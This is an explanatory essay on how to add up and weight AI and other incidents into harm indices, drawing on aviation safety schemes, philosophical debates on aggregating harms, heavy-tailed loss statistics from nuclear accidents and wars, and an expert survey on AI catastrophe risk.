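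Alarm procedures handle constant harms poorly, because such a harm sets off the alarm either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks monitor fraud. Banks expect fraud all the time, so they set a baseline and respond when losses exceed it by a certain amount. AI developers would first have to agree on common definitions and measure the harm continuously. Until then, each company in effect decides for itself how much harm is normal.

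Baselines are useful for triggering alarms but not for measuring total harm. If chatbots caused distress to 500,000 people every week, a system that recorded only increases would show nothing in a year when the number stayed flat. For a yearly figure, it would be better to estimate how many people chatbots made worse off, how badly and for how long, and to publish that estimate separately from the incidents. This requires a comparison with similar people who don't use chatbots, because many of the distressed users would have been distressed anyway.

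## Adding many incidents into one total

Once each incident has a single weight, there are three common ways to summarise a year. Let *wᵢ* be the weight of incident *i*, *n* the number of incidents, and *E* the exposure. Then

weighted sum: *T* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*

mean weight per incident = *T* / *n*

weighted rate = *T* / *E*.

The sum of the severity weights measures the total harm from the recorded incidents, and the mean measures the average harm per incident. The rate measures the recorded harm per unit of use.

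| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild incidents | 90 | 485 |
| Severe incidents | 10 | 15 |
| Trips | 10 million | 40 million |
| Weighted sum | 1,090 | 1,985 |
| Mean weight | 10.9 | 4.0 |
| Weighted rate per million trips | 109 | 49.6 |

The sum rose by 82%, while the mean fell by 64% and the rate by 54%. The second year had five more severe incidents, but the mean fell because mild incidents increased faster. The mean would also fall if editors recorded more trivial events, so it's a poor guide to whether harm is growing. A passenger deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs the rate, while a city needs the sum to decide how many ambulances to buy.

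Mengesha and colleagues sort harms into four trajectories according to whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising or falling. This service would be "mitigating" because use is growing and each trip is getting safer, even though total harm has nearly doubled.

Similarly, airlines' accident and fatal accident rates fell in 2025 but total deaths rose, according to *ICAO Analysis Reveals Major Priorities for Air Transport Safety* (Masson, 2026), which quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The airlines' trade association, IATA, publishes a rate called fatality risk, which weights each accident by the share of people on board who died. It rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights because of a few accidents, such as the crash of Air India 171, which killed 241 people on board, according to TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report*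 (2026). Under IATA's weights, a crash that kills all ten people on a small plane counts as much as one that kills everyone on a jumbo jet. That makes sense for measuring a passenger's risk, but not for measuring how many people died.

### Seventy-five self-driving incidents

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated a weighted sum for 75 incidents from the AIID that its classifiers had filed under autonomous vehicles, from July 2014 to February 2025. They gave the four severity levels weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, loosely modelled on the KABCO police scale. There were 33 negligible incidents, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe, so the total is 33 + 117 + 30 = 180.

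The three substantial incidents make up 4% of the count and 17% of the weighted total. Other weights give them very different shares.

| Weights for levels 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Share from the three most severe incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 75 | 4% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 120 | 7.5% |
| 1, 3, 10 | 180 | 17% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 723 | 41% |
| 1, 100, 10,000 | 33,933 | 88% |

With the steepest weights, three events make up almost all of the total. One was the Waze navigation app's role in a 2017 wildfire, and another was allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Only the third, in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, involved a self-driving car injuring someone.

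The choice of events looks odd because the researchers based the severity grades on a rating of each incident's overall impact on national security, not on injuries. They acknowledge that this rating is a poor substitute. Two well-known fatal crashes, a Tesla on Autopilot in May 2016 and an Uber test car in March 2018, are not among the severe incidents or the three substantial ones, so each must have a weight of 1 or 3.

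Abraham and colleagues report that the monthly count was flat, with a slope of +0.006 incidents per month (p = 0.775), while the weighted sum rose by 0.011 per month (p = 0.078). They suggest that incidents may be getting more severe but not more frequent. The weighted result is marginal at the usual 0.05 threshold, and neither the flat count nor the rise in the weighted sum is well supported.

The figures for the count are inconsistent. Over 128 months, the standard error of a slope is roughly the standard deviation of the monthly figures divided by 418. A slope of 0.006 with a p-value of 0.775 would require a standard deviation of about nine incidents a month, but no month had more than four. The study reports a variance of 0.75, or a standard deviation of 0.87, which would give the same slope a p-value below 0.01. The p-value of 0.775 may be left over from an earlier analysis that counted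 news reports, which vary much more from month to month.

A separate count regression in the same study also shows a clear rise, of 44% roughly every 37 months (p = 0.007), so the number of incidents probably increased. Relative to its own average, it rose at least as fast as the weighted sum, by about 1% a month compared with 0.8%. If so, the mean weight didn't increase, and there is no sign that the typical incident became more severe.

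The rise in the weighted sum depends on the grades of the two fatal crashes. Adding weight *x* to month *t* changes the slope by *x*(*t* − *t̄*)/Σ(*t* − *t̄*)², where *t̄* is the middle of the period. The crashes came 41.5 and 19.5 months before the middle, so giving them more weight lowers the slope. If both had been graded severe, with a weight of 50, the slope would fall by about 0.017 and the trend would be slightly downward. If both had been graded substantial, the grade for a single death on MIT FutureTech's scale, the slope would still be positive, at about 0.008. An analyst's grades for two of the 75 incidents can therefore determine whether the measured harm from self-driving cars rises or falls.

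### Reporting and exposure

Self-driving cars are one of the few AI systems for which an analyst can check a news-based database against official records. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and their autonomous miles every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID's incidents with 793 of these collision reports.

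From January 2019 to February 2025, the two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12. Shifting the AIID series by two months, to allow for delays in news coverage, raised the correlation to 0.20, which is still not statistically significant. The researchers also used each series to classify every month into a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The two classifications agreed barely more often than expected by chance (κ = 0.06).

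After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the average number of incidents in the AIID was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The researchers attribute this to heavier press coverage, although the difference is not statistically significant.

According to the mileage records, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The AIID recorded 39 incidents in that period, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate trended downward, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.274). The rate is also hard to interpret because the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California, so a crash in Arizona raises the rate even though miles driven there aren't counted.

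In a second case study, on deepfakes, the researchers had no such records, so they counted the GitHub stars (a kind of public bookmark) given to eight deepfake tools. They halved the value of each star every 24 months because tools go out of date. Stars measure interest in the tools rather than how many fakes people make, so dividing by them gives a very rough rate. Recorded incidents were also 88% higher when searches for "deepfake" were one standard deviation higher, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.121).

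Weights worsen the problem when journalists report severe incidents more often than minor ones. Suppose a database records 5% of minor incidents and 80% of severe ones, and gives a severe incident 100 times the weight of a minor one.

| | Year 1, happened | Year 1, recorded | Year 2, happened | Year 2, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents (weight 1) | 1,000 | 50 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Severe incidents (weight 100) | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
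| Weighted sum | 2,000 | 850 | 2,500 | 500 |

Total harm rose by 25%, but the recorded total fell by 41%. If each incident at severity level *k* has weight *wₖ* and the database records a share *qₖ* of them, the expected recorded total is the sum of *wₖqₖ* over all the incidents that happened. The reporting share acts as a second weight. A severe incident adds 80 points on average to the recorded total and a minor one adds 0.05, a ratio of 1,600 to 1 instead of the 100 to 1 that the analyst chose.

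An advantage of the weighted sum here is that it changes less than the count when the database records a larger share of minor incidents. If the database started recording 10% of them instead of 5%, the count for year 1 would rise by 86%, from 58 to 108, but the weighted sum would rise by only 6%. But the weighted sum is more sensitive to how many severe incidents are recorded. Recording all ten instead of eight would raise it by 24%, and the count by 3%.

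An analyst who knows the reporting shares can correct for underreporting by dividing each recorded weight by its share. In year 1 this gives 50/0.05 + 800/0.8 = 2,000, the true total. But the correction is only as accurate as the shares. If the analyst knows only that the database records between 2% and 10% of minor incidents, the 50 recorded ones could represent anywhere from 500 to 2,500.

Reporting delay is a smaller problem of the same kind. The self-driving incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened, so the latest months in any chart are incomplete. Abraham and colleagues adjusted for this by scaling up the figures for recent months.

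### The Aerospace Performance Factor

Aviation regulators have been adding up weighted incidents for nearly two decades, with much better data than AI databases have. At the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Lintner, Smith and Smurthwaite (2009), in *The Aerospace Performance Factor*, combined reports of near collisions in the air, controllers' and pilots' mistakes, and vehicles or people straying onto runways. Each type of event contributes

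incident count × weight / traffic count,

and the sum of these contributions is the index. It is a weighted rate. The chart shows each month relative to a baseline, the average of the 36 months from 2004 to 2006. Users can click on the line to see which types of event moved it, which is a feature any AI index should copy.

The weights come from experts, who compare two types of event at a time and judge how much more one threatens safety than the other, on a nine-step scale from "equal" to "extreme". A method called the Analytic Hierarchy Process turns their judgments into weights that add up to 1. If experts judged controllers' errors three times as risky as pilots' errors and six times as risky as near collisions, the weights would be 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11.

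This procedure suits events of roughly similar importance. In the standard version, the highest rating, "extreme," means nine times as much, so a single comparison can't record that one event is a thousand times worse than another. An analyst could get larger ratios by grouping events into a hierarchy and multiplying the weights, but would need several layers to cover the difference between an offensive chatbot reply and a death. The weights also have to add up to 1, so adding a new type of event lowers the other weights, and the analyst has to recalculate past years.

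The airline easyJet, Britain's air traffic service and others took up the method. *Progressing the aerospace performance factor toward nonlinear interactions* criticizes the index for just adding its components, which misses how one kind of problem can make another more dangerous. For example, a vehicle on a runway is a greater threat when controllers are also making more mistakes. The paper proposes asking experts how much each type of event affects the others and including their answers in the weights. A review by Roelen, Piric and de Boer raises a more basic objection, that aviation has mostly measured safety by counting adverse events, which are very rare compared with the number of flights.

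### The European Risk Classification Scheme

European regulators score each aviation event by how close it came to an accident and how bad that accident would have been, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020). An assessor first chooses the worst likely accident and gives it a letter, which depends mainly on how many people could have died. The assessor then adds up the weights of the safety barrier that stopped the accident and any barriers still in place behind it. The barriers include aircraft design (weighted 5), warning systems (3), late recovery (1) and luck or other protections (1). The sum gives a score from 0, meaning the accident happened, to 9.

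To let analysts add events together, the regulation gives every combination a number. These are the numbers for accidents that happened.

| Deaths | Value | Value relative to one death |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 20 to 100 | 500,000 | 50 |
| 2 to 19 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| None, injuries only | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Each extra point on the barrier score divides the value by ten. Suppose two large airliners are on course to collide. If a warning system prevents the collision while late recovery and luck are still available, the barrier weights add up to 5 (3 + 1 + 1), which gives a barrier score of 3, and the event counts 1,000. If the warning fails and a pilot swerves at the last second, the weights add up to 2 (1 + 1), which gives a barrier score of 1, and the event counts 100,000, as much as ten accidents with one death each.

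The regulation's scheme treats near misses more carefully than AI databases do, because it distinguishes them by how close they came to an accident. But its totals depend heavily on the assumption that each step makes an accident ten times less likely, and the regulation contains no data to support this. The scheme's lowest and highest values differ by a factor of a trillion.

An older method for airlines, described in ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), also adds up event scores, but its default values run only from 1 to 2,500. ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2021) says the European scheme follows the same principles, and calls adding individual event risks an adequate way to monitor safety. Two schemes with the same purpose and similar logic can therefore give very different answers for how many trivial events equal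 a disaster. The 2024 guidance notes that nobody has reviewed the older method since 2010, and that users need a model of the barriers in their own field before they can apply it. AI has no agreed model of that kind.

The *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) shows that the most common score under the scheme is X9, the code for a potential disaster with nearly every barrier intact. Almost 55,000 records from 2023 and 2024 have this score. Together they add up to about 55 points, less than a single X4, which is worth 100.

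Mistakes in high scores therefore matter far more than mistakes in low ones. EASA found 195 records scored X3 that were also labelled "occurrence without safety effect". At 1,000 points each, these records add as much to the total as about 20 accidents with one death each. Around one in five of the scored accidents and serious incidents had a low-risk score, which EASA also considers inconsistent.

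Scoring has been mandatory since January 2023, but only 46% of the roughly 690,000 records from the first two years have a score. One country accounts for 83,512 of the 87,391 records marked "pending". If that country cleared its backlog, the European total would rise without any change in safety.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regards a high rate of reports as a sign of a healthy safety culture. The rate rose from 15 per 1,000 airport movements in 2016 to 35 in 2024. A rise in accidents, by contrast, is plainly bad. If an AI index adds minor reports to serious harms, readers can't tell from a higher total whether developers have become more honest or systems have become more dangerous.

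### Do harms add up morally?

Even with perfect reporting, a weighted sum assumes that enough small harms are together as bad as one large harm. The US transport department's fractions imply that 334 minor injuries are slightly worse than a death. The crime surveys can't show whether that is right, because they measured public ratings rather than harm. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly by asking whom to rescue when not everyone can be rescued.

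In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross defended full aggregation, arguing that enough mild headaches are worse than a death. His premise is that for any harm, some larger number of slightly milder harms is worse. If this holds at every step from death down to mild headaches, and if "worse than" is transitive (A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C), then some number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

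The department's fractions can supply the steps. Two critical injuries are worse than one death, three severe injuries are worse than one critical, three serious are worse than one severe, three moderate are worse than one serious, and sixteen minor are worse than one moderate. By transitivity, 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 16 = 864 minor injuries are worse than one death. The figure is higher than 334 only because each step rounds up. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny transitivity, as Larry Temkin does. Denying transitivity would rule out any severity index, because the ordering of numbers is transitive.

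Norcross also pointed out that people already accept such trade-offs. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many American lives, but few people think the government must impose one. If they are right, the convenience of many drivers can outweigh some deaths. A critic could reply that drivers accept a small risk for their own convenience, which is different from letting an identified person die to spare others a headache. Deaths in an incident database have already happened to particular people, but regulators mostly use the database to make decisions about future risks, so both sides have a point.

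### Taurek and Scanlon against adding

John Taurek rejected adding altogether in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Suppose you have a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek would flip a coin to give everyone an equal chance. He argued that each of the five would lose only their own life, so nobody would suffer five deaths. In his view, five deaths therefore aren't simply worse than one, although they are worse for more people.

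Most philosophers find this hard to accept. T. M. Scanlon, drawing on work by Frances Kamm, argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that if one life is at stake on each side, adding a second person to one side should break the tie, because otherwise that person's life would make no difference to the decision. Michael Otsuka replied that the extra person breaks the tie only in combination with someone else, so the argument still depends on adding up lives.

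Taurek's view is also compatible with some official uses of death counts. He allowed that a coast guard might have to rescue the larger group, because the people who depend on it could all have agreed to that policy before anyone knew which group they would be in. A regulator deciding which AI systems to inspect is in much the same position, and can count deaths on the grounds that doing so gives each person the best chance of survival.

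Scanlon opposed adding up small harms to outweigh a large one. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, where he is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once means interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon held that the station should free Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint that comes close to his. On his view, the number of people in Jones's position still matters.

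### Limited aggregation

Alex Voorhoeve took a middle position in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), arguing that small harms can together outweigh a larger one, but only if each is serious enough in comparison to be relevant. Many people think it is right to save a large number of people from paralysis rather than one from death, but wrong to save any number from a headache instead. Voorhoeve explains the difference by what people may do for themselves. Someone may reasonably avoid their own paralysis instead of saving a stranger's life, but may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

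An analyst could turn this into a rule by ignoring any harm with less than a tenth of the weight of the worst harm in the comparison, and adding up the rest. Any cut-off, including a tenth, is arbitrary. With the department's fractions, if the worst harm is a death, the rule would narrowly include a serious injury (0.105) and ignore a moderate injury (0.047).

This rule can produce circular rankings. Suppose the only harms over three years were one death in the first year, 20 serious injuries in the second and 100 moderate injuries in the third.

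- The serious injuries (2.1) are worse than the death (1).
- The moderate injuries (4.7) are worse than the serious ones (2.1), because each is almost half as bad and therefore relevant.
- The death is worse than the moderate injuries, because these are too minor to count against it.

No set of yearly scores can reproduce these three rankings. If all three years are compared together, the death determines the cut-off and the year of serious injuries ranks worst. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice between two options can depend on which other options are available. That may be tolerable in a rescue, but a regulator can't easily defend an index in which adding 2027 changes how 2025 and 2026 rank against each other.

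Patrick Tomlin raised a related problem in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017). Adding the same harm to both sides of a comparison can reverse the ranking. Suppose one year has 500 moderate injuries, which total 23.5, and another has 30 serious ones, which total 3.15. The first year is worse. If one person also died in each year, the moderate injuries would no longer count, and the totals would be 1 for the first year and 4.15 for the second. The second year would then be worse.

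Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) uses risk to argue that no version of limited aggregation works. Almost anyone would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of death to cure a migraine. If a billion people accept it, about one will die and the rest will be cured. Anyone who defends limited aggregation and approves of each choice must therefore explain why they object to the overall result, when each person had good reason to accept the risk.

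### What each view implies for the weights

Suppose three years have the same exposure and complete reporting. One has a single death (a weighted total of 1.0), another has 20 serious injuries (2.1), and the third has 1,000 minor injuries (3.0).

| View | Weighting rule | Years, from worst to least bad |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation (Norcross) | Give every harm a fixed weight and add them all | Minor injuries, serious injuries, death |
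| No aggregation (Taurek) | Compare only the worst loss to any one person | Death, serious injuries, minor injuries |
| No trade-offs between levels (strict reading of Scanlon) | Count harms at the worst level, and use lower levels only to break ties | Death, serious injuries, minor injuries |
| Limited aggregation (Voorhoeve) | Drop harms below a tenth of the worst one, then add the rest | Serious injuries, death, minor injuries |

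Taurek's rule and the strict reading of Scanlon agree here, but a second death in the first year would make that year worse under the strict reading and not under Taurek's rule. Scanlon was open to the idea that somewhat less serious harms might sometimes count against a death, so his considered view may be closer to Voorhoeve's.

An analyst can get the strict ranking from a weighted sum by making the steps between weights very large. If a database holds at most 1,000 harms and each level has more than 1,000 times the weight of the one below, no number of lower-level harms in it can outweigh a single higher-level one. But this ratio has to increase as the database grows. Weights large enough to keep 1,000 minor harms from outweighing a death may be too small for a million, and AI systems can easily cause that many.

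For most AI indices, publishing several totals instead of one is probably the best compromise. Deaths and serious injuries can go into one total, since most people accept trade-offs between them, and mild distress and minor losses into another. Each total then gives consistent rankings, and a billion annoying chatbot replies can't hide a death, nor can a change in how many of them get reported. The analyst still has to draw a line between the two totals, and harms just on either side of it will get very different treatment.

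Taurek and Scanlon object to adding harms across different people, so their objections don't apply to many small harms to the same person. A thousand abusive messages to one teenager could ruin their life, while one message each to a thousand people might leave nobody much worse off. A weighted sum that scores each message separately treats the two cases alike, so the analyst should add up the harm to each person first and then grade the result. This requires knowing which harms happened to the same person, but news reports about large-scale abuse often give only the number of messages.

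## What totals and averages do to rare extreme events

A total can mislead when a few rare events cause most of the harm, even if every harm is in the same unit and everyone agrees to add them up. If the weights rise too slowly with harm, or stop rising at some point, a disaster counts as only slightly worse than an ordinary incident. Weights proportional to harm avoid this, but then one or two events determine the total, and it can jump from year to year by chance alone.

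### A Pareto distribution

A distribution is heavy-tailed if a few extreme events make up a large share of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible harm is 1, the chance that an event's harm exceeds *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = *x*^(−α),

where α is the tail exponent. The smaller the exponent, the heavier the tail. With α = 1.2, about 6% of events exceed 10, 0.4% exceed 100 and 0.025% exceed 1,000. The median harm is 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.8. The mean is α/(α − 1) = 6, more than three times the median, because the 0.4% of events above 100 account for 40% of all the harm.

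Suppose an analyst caps harm at 100, so that anything worse counts as 100. The mean becomes

1 + (1 − 100^(−0.2)) / 0.2 ≈ 4.0.

The cap affects one event in 250 and removes a third of the harm. A severity scale with an open-ended top level has the same effect, because it gives every event past the last threshold the same weight.

Compressed weights make the average even less sensitive to extreme events. Suppose each tenfold increase in harm raises severity by one level, and the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The average weight is then 1.067. If every event with harm above 100 had stopped just short of 100, total harm would again fall by a third, but the average weight would fall only to 1.063.

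Suppose each event's weight equals its harm, and a register records 1,000 events a year from this distribution. In one year out of ten, the worst event is below about 160, and such a year typically totals around 4,000. In another year out of ten, the worst event is above about 2,060. A year whose worst event is about 2,060 typically totals around 6,800. An analyst who compared these two years would report a 70% rise in harm, although the underlying danger was the same.

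### Why the average usually comes out too low

Most samples from a heavy-tailed distribution contain too few of the extreme events that raise the true mean. The table shows the median size of the worst event in samples from the same Pareto distribution, and the expected average harm in a sample whose worst event is that size.

| Events in the sample | Typical worst event | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
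| 100 | 63 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 429 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 2,924 | 5.1 |
| True mean | | 6.0 |

The average of even 10,000 events is typically 15% below the true mean. In large samples, about five averages in six are too low. The sixth includes an enormous event and is too high by enough to make the sample mean correct on average.

If the exponent is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Any sample still has a finite average, but that average tends to rise as the sample grows. With an exponent of 0.55, a sample ten times as large typically has an average more than six times as high. Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that the usual laws of large numbers then fail, so collecting more data doesn't bring the average closer to a true value.

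Real losses can't be infinite, because money and people are finite. So when a fitted model has an infinite mean, the actual expected loss depends on the largest possible loss, which may not be clear from the data.

### Tail exponents in other fields

AI incident databases are young, but other fields have decades or centuries of losses to study. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiled the costs of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed battle deaths in 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covered 565 conflicts over 2,000 years and included civilian deaths. Chen and Wang collected published estimates for banks, cyberattacks and natural disasters.

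| Losses | Events used for the tail | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents since 1980, cost | 59 above $20 million | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Interstate wars, battle deaths | 51 above 7,061 deaths | 0.53 |
| Armed conflicts, all casualties | 331 above 25,000 casualties | 0.67 |
| Banks' operational losses | Eight lines of business | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Cyber losses | Two sets of studies | 0.6 to 0.7 |
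| Earthquake losses | Seismic theory | 0.6 to 1.5 |

Most of these exponents are below 1, so the fitted models have no finite mean. The war studies use other forms of the exponent, and the table shows them converted to the α used above.

The Hill method is a common way to estimate the exponent. The analyst takes the *k* largest losses, divides each by the smallest of them, and averages the natural logarithms of the resulting ratios. The estimate is 1 divided by that average. If the five largest losses are $32 million, $16 million, $8 million, $4 million and $2 million, the average logarithm is 1.39 and the estimated exponent is 0.72.

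Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of a sample. For a database of 1,800 AI incidents, that would be 18 to 90 events. With 18 events, an estimate of 0.9 has a 95% range of about 0.5 to 1.3, so the analyst couldn't tell whether the mean is finite. The method also requires amounts, such as dollars or deaths, but most AI incident records have only a severity grade.

The estimates in the other fields are uncertain too. Six of the eight exponents for banks are below 1, but only two are significantly below it. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) says that infinite-mean models fit such data better overall, but that nobody can be sure any real dataset came from an infinite-mean process.

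### Nuclear accidents

In the 2015 nuclear study, the 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), the version published two years later, puts the combined cost of Chernobyl and Fukushima at nearly five times that of the other 173 events, or about 83% of the total.

The nuclear industry's safety record looks different depending on the statistic used. The number of accidents per reactor that cost over $20 million fell from the 1970s and has been roughly stable since the late 1980s. Their median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier. The two most expensive accidents happened in decades when a regulator tracking only the count and the median would have seen steady progress.

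The expected yearly loss from nuclear accidents depends on the cost of the worst possible accident, which nobody knows. Wheatley and colleagues estimate an average loss of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if the worst possible accident is ten times as expensive. In the 2015 version of their study, they gave a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. In the 2017 version, they lengthened that period to 60 to 150 years.

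Wheatley and colleagues criticise the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to grade accidents from 1 (anomaly) to 7 (major accident). Each level is supposed to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below, but in their data costs rise only about 2.7-fold per level, and accidents at levels 3 and 4 have similar costs. A line fitted to their data predicts that a level 7 accident would cost about $4.5 billion. Fukushima cost around $160 billion, and would have to be rated 10.6 to fit the line.

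INES was designed to measure radiological severity, not financial loss, which explains part of this mismatch. But Wheatley and colleagues found that the grades are also inconsistent with the amount of radiation released, and that the largest releases are graded too low. Only 72 of the 174 accidents have a grade. Adding up INES levels would hide disasters in both ways, because the scale is capped at 7 and the weights rise by only one per level, so seven anomalies (level 1) would count as much as Fukushima (level 7).

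There is some evidence that the worst nuclear accidents are even larger than a Pareto tail predicts. Four accidents, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, released far more radiation than the pattern of smaller releases suggests. Wheatley and colleagues call such events "dragon-kings" and attribute them to failures that run out of control. The statistical test for radiation is just significant (p = 0.04) but uses only 15 releases. The test for costs isn't significant at the usual threshold, with p-values around 0.1.

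Engineers' models had not predicted a heavy tail. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared the damage in simulated accidents with the costs of 99 real events, and found that the simulations underestimated the frequency of billion-dollar accidents about a hundredfold. Specialists reply that most of these models cover only failures that start inside the plant during normal operation. Fukushima began with an earthquake and a tsunami, so the comparison is partly unfair, but anyone who treated the models' results as the total risk would still have badly underestimated it.

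### Wars and the long peace

War researchers mostly agree that war sizes are heavy-tailed. A heavy tail makes trends very hard to detect, so researchers disagree about whether war has declined.

Clauset defined a large war as one with more than 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen such wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset kept the dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly gave each one a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. Under this model, the post-1940 pattern would have to continue for about another century to be statistically significant evidence of a change.

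Cirillo and Taleb also found no evidence of a decline, and estimated how far the historical record understates the average death toll of a war. Their fitted tail has an infinite mean, but no war can kill more people than are alive. They therefore transformed the data to remove that limit, fitted the tail and transformed the result back. After adjusting past wars to today's population, they estimated that the true mean was 1.9 to 2.9 times the recorded average, depending on the smallest conflict they included. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) later put the ratio at three or more.

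Raising the limit from 7.2 billion to 9 billion people increased the estimate by only about 9%. This makes the correction more dependable than the one for nuclear costs, since its limit is the world's population, which is roughly known, rather than the unknown cost of the worst possible nuclear accident.

Other researchers do find a decline. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same database as Clauset with methods designed to detect a change in a heavy-tailed series, and their best candidate for a turning point was 1950. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes in the 19th century and around 1950.

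In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel object to the database itself because it includes early wars only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the 19th century look more peaceful than it was. They used a newer list of 252 conventional wars since 1800 and found strong evidence that such wars became rarer after 1950.

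The evidence for a decline in war is stronger when researchers divide deaths by world population. Clauset objects that this assumes violence grows in proportion to population, and that if it doesn't, dividing by a growing population would make war appear to decline even if nothing about it had changed. AI analysts face the same dispute over which measure of exposure to divide by, and they have a much shorter record.

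### What an empty top level can rule out

If an incident database contains no catastrophes, they add zero to every total, whatever weight the analyst gives them, even though there may still be a risk of one.

If the chance of a catastrophe in each period is *p*, the chance of *n* periods in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* periods without a catastrophe, the highest *p* compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 0.05. When *n* is large, that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

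Suppose a database has covered six years without a catastrophe. The exact formula, which is better than 3/*n* for so few periods, gives a chance of up to 39% a year. Dividing the six years into 72 months doesn't lower this limit, because it becomes about 4% a month, which is still 39% over a year. If a catastrophe means a million deaths, the record alone is compatible with anything from zero to hundreds of thousands of expected deaths a year.

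The 39% figure is an upper limit and does not show that the risk is near 39%. The calculation also assumes that the chance stays the same, which is a poor assumption for AI because developers keep releasing more capable systems and people use them more. A robotaxi service with 40 million trips and no mass-casualty crash can rule out a rate above 3 in 40 million. If it then grows to 400 million trips a year, that limit would allow up to 30 such crashes a year.

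### How experts spread probability over severity levels

With no catastrophes to count, the main alternative is to ask experts. In MIT FutureTech's survey in late 2025, 272 experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels for each risk they knew about, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. The experts saw each other's ratings and reasons over three rounds and could revise their answers.

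*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that respondents, on average, gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. It also gives results for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
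| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost identical average severities, but the chance of catastrophe is about 1.7 times as high for dangerous capabilities. Anyone who ranked the risks by average severity alone would miss most of that difference.

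The survey's website has a chart that plots average severity against the chance of harm at level 3 or above. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the chart with a risk that has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic. Its average severity is 2.55 and its chance of harm at level 3 or above is 50%. A second risk, with a 45% chance of minor harm and a 55% chance of substantial harm, would have the same average but look slightly worse on the chart, because its chance of harm at level 3 or above is 55%. Yet on the survey's scale for physical harm, the second risk can't kill more than 99 people, while the first has a 5% chance of killing over a million.

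The percentages are averages of personal judgements. The intervals show how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, so a narrow interval doesn't mean the panel is right. The researchers warn that the experts may be more worried about AI than other specialists, since some volunteered and each rated only risks in their own areas. The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is.

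"Catastrophic" also covers very different outcomes. A loss of $100 billion is enough, so an accident as expensive as Fukushima would qualify even if it killed few people or none. Adding the 24 probabilities wouldn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one event could fall under several risks. The survey didn't ask for that chance.

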